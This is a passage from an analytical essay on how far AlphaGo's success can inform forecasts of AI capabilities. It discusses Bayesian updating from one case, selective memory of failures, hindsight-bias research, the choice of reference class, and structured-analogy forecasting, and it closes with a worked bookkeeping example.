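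| Condition | Go | Mathematics | Driving | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes, once a problem is in Lean | For traffic, but not for how people behave | For a few tasks |
| Cheap simulation | Yes | Yes, a computer can check attempted proofs | Partly, since simulated people may act unlike real ones | For software and games, rarely for work with people |
| Clear result | Yes | Yes for a formal proof, less so for whether an idea is interesting | Accidents are clear but rare | For tests, but often not for long projects |
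| Self-generated data | Yes, by self-play | Yes, from attempted proofs | Partly | Where a program can check the output |
| Concentrated funding | Yes, from about 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes, far more than for Go |

Go meets all five conditions partly because researchers chose it for its convenience. Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, says in a podcast quoted by ITPro that Go seemed the perfect challenge because it has simple rules but complex play. In Fast Company Middle East (2026), Hassabis describes games as a "microcosm of something important in real life" that researchers can practise many times. Few jobs allow that much practice, so a field's favourite test case is likely to be easier for AI than the work it is meant to represent.

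All five conditions held in Go, so the case cannot show which ones mattered. Any one of them, or any combination, might have been enough, which leaves 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible explanations. Comparing Go with driving rules out only one of these, that funding alone is enough, because driving had concentrated funding and still came later than forecast.

How well AlphaGo serves as an analogy for general AI depends on the task. It is a reasonable analogy for writing a program that must pass a set of tests, but a poor one for running a hospital, where the effects of a bad decision may take years to show up and nobody can replay the year with a different decision.

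### What one success adds to a forecast

Let p be the share of capabilities that arrive soon after their ingredients seem complete. A forecaster who knows nothing about p might start with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and has a mean of 1/2.

The forecaster then learns of one success. A success has probability p, so high values of p become more likely in proportion to p itself, and the new distribution has density 2p. Its mean is

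∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

The probability that p is below x is x², so the middle 90% of the distribution runs from √0.05 to √0.95, or about 0.22 to 0.97. After hearing about AlphaGo, this forecaster should still consider it possible that three out of four such capabilities arrive late.

A forecaster who already has evidence should change their estimate less in response to a single case. Someone who had seen five successes and five failures would raise their estimated probability of success from 0.50 to only 0.54 after one more success.

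The uniform prior may also give probabilities that are too high. *Thoughts on short timelines* criticises people who give general AI a 10% chance within ten years just because they are unsure. The same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system. With 20 such possibilities, all independent, the chance of at least one happening within the decade would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, which seems too high given how rarely such things have happened.

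The calculation so far assumes that the forecaster was as likely to hear about a failure as about a success, which is rarely true. For example, people write tenth-anniversary articles about AlphaGo, but not about the premature forecasts for driverless cars and radiologists.

Let f be the chance that people remember a failure, relative to the chance that they remember a success. The probability that a remembered case is a success is then

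p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Using this in place of p gives the following results.

| Failures remembered, relative to successes (f) | Mean of p after one success | Middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.19 to 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.12 to 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.07 to 0.95 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

If people remember only one failure in ten, hearing about AlphaGo should raise the estimate of p from 0.50 to 0.56 instead of 0.67. If they remember no failures, another success story is no evidence about p, because the forecaster would have heard one whatever p was.

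The remedy is to collect cases by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as every public claim made in 2016 that a capability was less than five years away. Even a short list is better than one case. Adding one success (olympiad mathematics) and two failures (driving and radiology) returns the mean to 0.50 and narrows the middle 90% to 0.19–0.81. But those three cases are famous too, so they aren't a fair sample either.

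### Why the past looks predictable

Knowing that AlphaGo won makes its success seem more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes three experiments on this effect. In the first, Israeli students read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For some groups, the description ended with a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so most of these sentences were false.

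| Outcome of the war | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across the events, telling people an outcome raised their estimate of its probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The estimated odds roughly doubled, and they rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

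The students also rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who were not told the outcome gave it 4.28, those told that the British won gave it 5.78, and those told that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.11. Knowing the outcome can similarly affect how relevant ingredients seem when people list them afterwards. The move-predicting networks of December 2014 look decisive now, but they might seem unimportant if AlphaGo had lost.

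In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The average effect was still 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. He also cites a study in which people estimated how likely various events were to happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

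A forecaster could try to correct for hindsight bias. Suppose it seems obvious today that an informed person in early 2015 would have given even odds that a program would beat a top Go player within two years. If hindsight doubles the odds, that person would actually have given odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%. This correction is crude because the estimate of doubling comes from students reading 150-word stories.

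Later evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. A 2021 replication with 890 people found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of people who don't. The database records the other two as failures. One of them, *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. Rubin quotes a 2026 study in which Blank and colleagues conclude that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

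Hindsight bias probably exists, but its size seems to vary a lot with the setting. It could matter in histories of technology. Meuer (2022) notes that earlier research had found it in Wikipedia articles, which many people use to look up when an ingredient appeared.

People also sometimes exaggerate how surprising a success was. Graepel recalls that nobody expected a solution to Go any time soon, but Hsu had forecast one by 2017 and Michael Bowling by 2020. A surprising success makes a better story for the people who achieved it, while someone who wants to show that existing ingredients determine when a capability arrives has a reason to remember it as inevitable.

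According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. For AlphaGo, that means first reading the papers and interviews from 2014, then listing the ingredients from those alone.

### Choosing the ingredients and the reference class

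Whether a capability counts as assembled from existing ingredients can depend on how broadly a forecaster describes them. A broad list for Go contains neural networks, tree search, self-play, fast processors and money, all of which existed by about 2012. A more specific list adds a value network that works on the full board, which DeepMind first built in 2015. AlphaGo supports the argument that capabilities come from existing ingredients only if the forecaster uses the broad list.

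The ingredients for self-driving cars in 2015 can also be listed broadly or narrowly. The broad list contains sensors, detailed maps, networks that recognise objects, and money, all of which existed. The narrow list adds data on rare situations and a reliable feedback signal for them, which were missing. Someone who uses the broad list for Go and the narrow list for driving can explain both outcomes, but could have chosen those lists only after seeing the outcomes.

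To avoid this, a forecaster can state each ingredient as a test that a system either passes or fails, and use the same level of detail in every case. "A network that evaluates Go positions" is too vague, because weak ones existed in the 1990s. "A network that predicts the winner from a full-board position about as well as playing the game out from there many times" is specific enough for a forecaster to identify when it was first achieved.

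Choosing a reference class leaves just as much freedom. *Thoughts on short timelines* states its class openly, which few such arguments do. It treats intelligence as a gradual attribute of a technology that receives a lot of investment, like the top speed of cars or computer memory. Such attributes usually improve smoothly, so Baumann expected smooth progress towards general AI. He mentioned an exception that AI Impacts had found within this class, the land speed records set by jet-propelled cars, but set it aside because the jump did not feel large enough to be analogous.

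Baumann may have been right about the exception. But if forecasters can drop a case from the class because its outcome doesn't fit, they can no longer use the class to test anything. AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare, so Baumann could have kept the exception and reported a low rate of jumps instead of none.

People can also agree on how to describe the target and still disagree about what follows. Baumann thought that if intelligence is a collection of many skills, progress has to come on many fronts and will therefore be slow. Matthew, a commenter on his post, also saw intelligence as a collection of skills, but noted that machines were mastering them one after another. He gave general AI at least a 20% chance by 2030. Another commenter, Brian, replied that coordinating the separate skills might be the hardest part. Brian was thinking of whole jobs, such as a company executive's,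 while Matthew was thinking of benchmarks. Matthew expected machines to do very well on benchmarks within a decade, and he has mostly been right.

### What a single case can establish

One case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. AlphaGo refuted the claim that computers would need a century to catch up with the best Go players, and AlphaGo Zero refuted the claim that a program needs human games to do so. Autonomous driving refutes the claim that a capability always arrives within a few years once an expert says that all the pieces exist. In the calculation above, one genuine success rules out p = 0 and one genuine failure rules out p = 1, even if people remember the other cases selectively.

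A single case can refute a claim that something can never happen, which is useful because people often make such claims. Someone who says that machines can never do a task without understanding it as people do has to account for AlphaGo's success at Go. But refuting such a claim doesn't show that machines will do a given task soon.

A single case also contains many smaller observations. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examine how organisations learn from events too rare to provide a proper sample. They describe two strategies: experiencing the event more richly and simulating experience that never took place.

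For AlphaGo, the first strategy means studying the evidence surrounding the match as well as its result. DeepMind's tests of the program with parts removed help separate competing explanations. If hardware were the whole explanation, tree search with only the quick random games should have been strong on the same machine, but it was 1,433 Elo points weaker than the full program. If money were the whole explanation, a couple of researchers at Facebook should not have been able to match the best established programs, but they did.

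Simulating a historical case can show what would have happened under different conditions. The experiment with a modern chess program on slowed hardware did this for Deep Blue, and Karpathy's reconstruction did it for LeCun's 1989 network. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for Go, in which a small team would get only the papers and computing power of 2013 and build the strongest program it could.

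Observations from one case overlap, so they count for less than the same number of separate cases. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which they use when several answers come from the same household. If n observations have an average correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. DeepMind tested seven versions of its program. If r is 0.5, which is a guess, they are worth 1.75 independent observations about what makes a Go program strong. They still add nothing about how often other fields resemble Go. March and his colleagues warn that the methods they describe do not guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement about what happened.

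A single case can also matter more than one data point by changing how people weigh the other cases. *Learning What is Similar* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) models people who estimate probabilities from past cases and give more weight to the more similar ones. They learn from experience which similarities are important, so a new precedent can change the weight they give to every other case.

AlphaGo plausibly gave forecasters reason to group Go with different tasks. Before 2016, it was natural to group Go with other tasks that seem to require intuition, because strong players often can't explain their moves. Afterwards, it made more sense to group Go with tasks in which a program can generate its own practice and check the result. A forecaster who made that change would have become more optimistic about mathematics but hardly more optimistic about driving, while one who learned only that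 AI was progressing faster than expected would have become more optimistic about both.

### Using several analogies at once

People who rely on one analogy usually pick the first that comes to mind. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a more disciplined method by asking experts to predict the decisions people would make in eight conflict situations. In the structured version, experts list analogies, rate how similar each one is to the target situation, and match each analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast from those answers.

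| Method | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The experts without a method did little better than chance. Letting experts work together did not improve the structured forecasts.

The 60% figure is harder to interpret than the 46%, because experts with direct experience may also have known more about conflicts in general and done better with any method. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa et al., 2014) found that structured analogies were on average only 8.4% more accurate than unaided judgement in forecasting the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics. Neither study tested forecasts of when a technology would arrive, so the method is promising but unproven for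 AI.

Adapted to AI capabilities, it could work like this:

1. Write down the capability, the level, the test that would show it, and a deadline.
2. Ask several people separately to list past cases in which the main ingredients seemed to be in place. Require each of them to include cases that came late or haven't arrived.
3. Describe the conditions in each case from documents written at the time, using the five conditions in the table above or another fixed list.
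4. Rate each case's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, with a reason, and don't change the ratings afterwards.
5. Record whether each capability arrived within the same length of time as the deadline allows.
6. Have somebody else calculate the forecast.
7. Repeat the calculation with each case left out in turn.

For the sixth step, Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the analogy that the expert rated as closest. A weighted average uses more of the information:

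P = Σ sᵢxᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the similarity of case i, and xᵢ is 1 if the capability arrived in time and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the target is an AI system that keeps a small company's accounts for a year with no more errors than a good bookkeeper, and the deadline is three years away. The similarity ratings below are invented.

| Past case | Similarity | Arrived within three years? | Reason for the rating |
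|---|---|---|---|
| Beating a top Go player | 3 | Yes | Fixed rules, but errors in accounts may surface months later |
| Olympiad silver medal | 4 | Yes | A computer can check the arithmetic, but not whether an invoice is genuine |
| Driving wherever people drive | 5 | No | Many rare situations |
| Reading common scans completely | 6 | No | Confidential records, rare cases, and someone is liable for mistakes |

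The weighted average is 7/18, or 39%. The closest case, radiology, came late, so a forecaster who used only the closest analogy would predict that the system will not arrive in time. Leaving out Go lowers the average to 27%, and leaving out radiology raises it to 58%. With so few cases, the forecaster can't justify a range much narrower than 27% to 58%, and should look for more cases before adjusting the ratings of these four.
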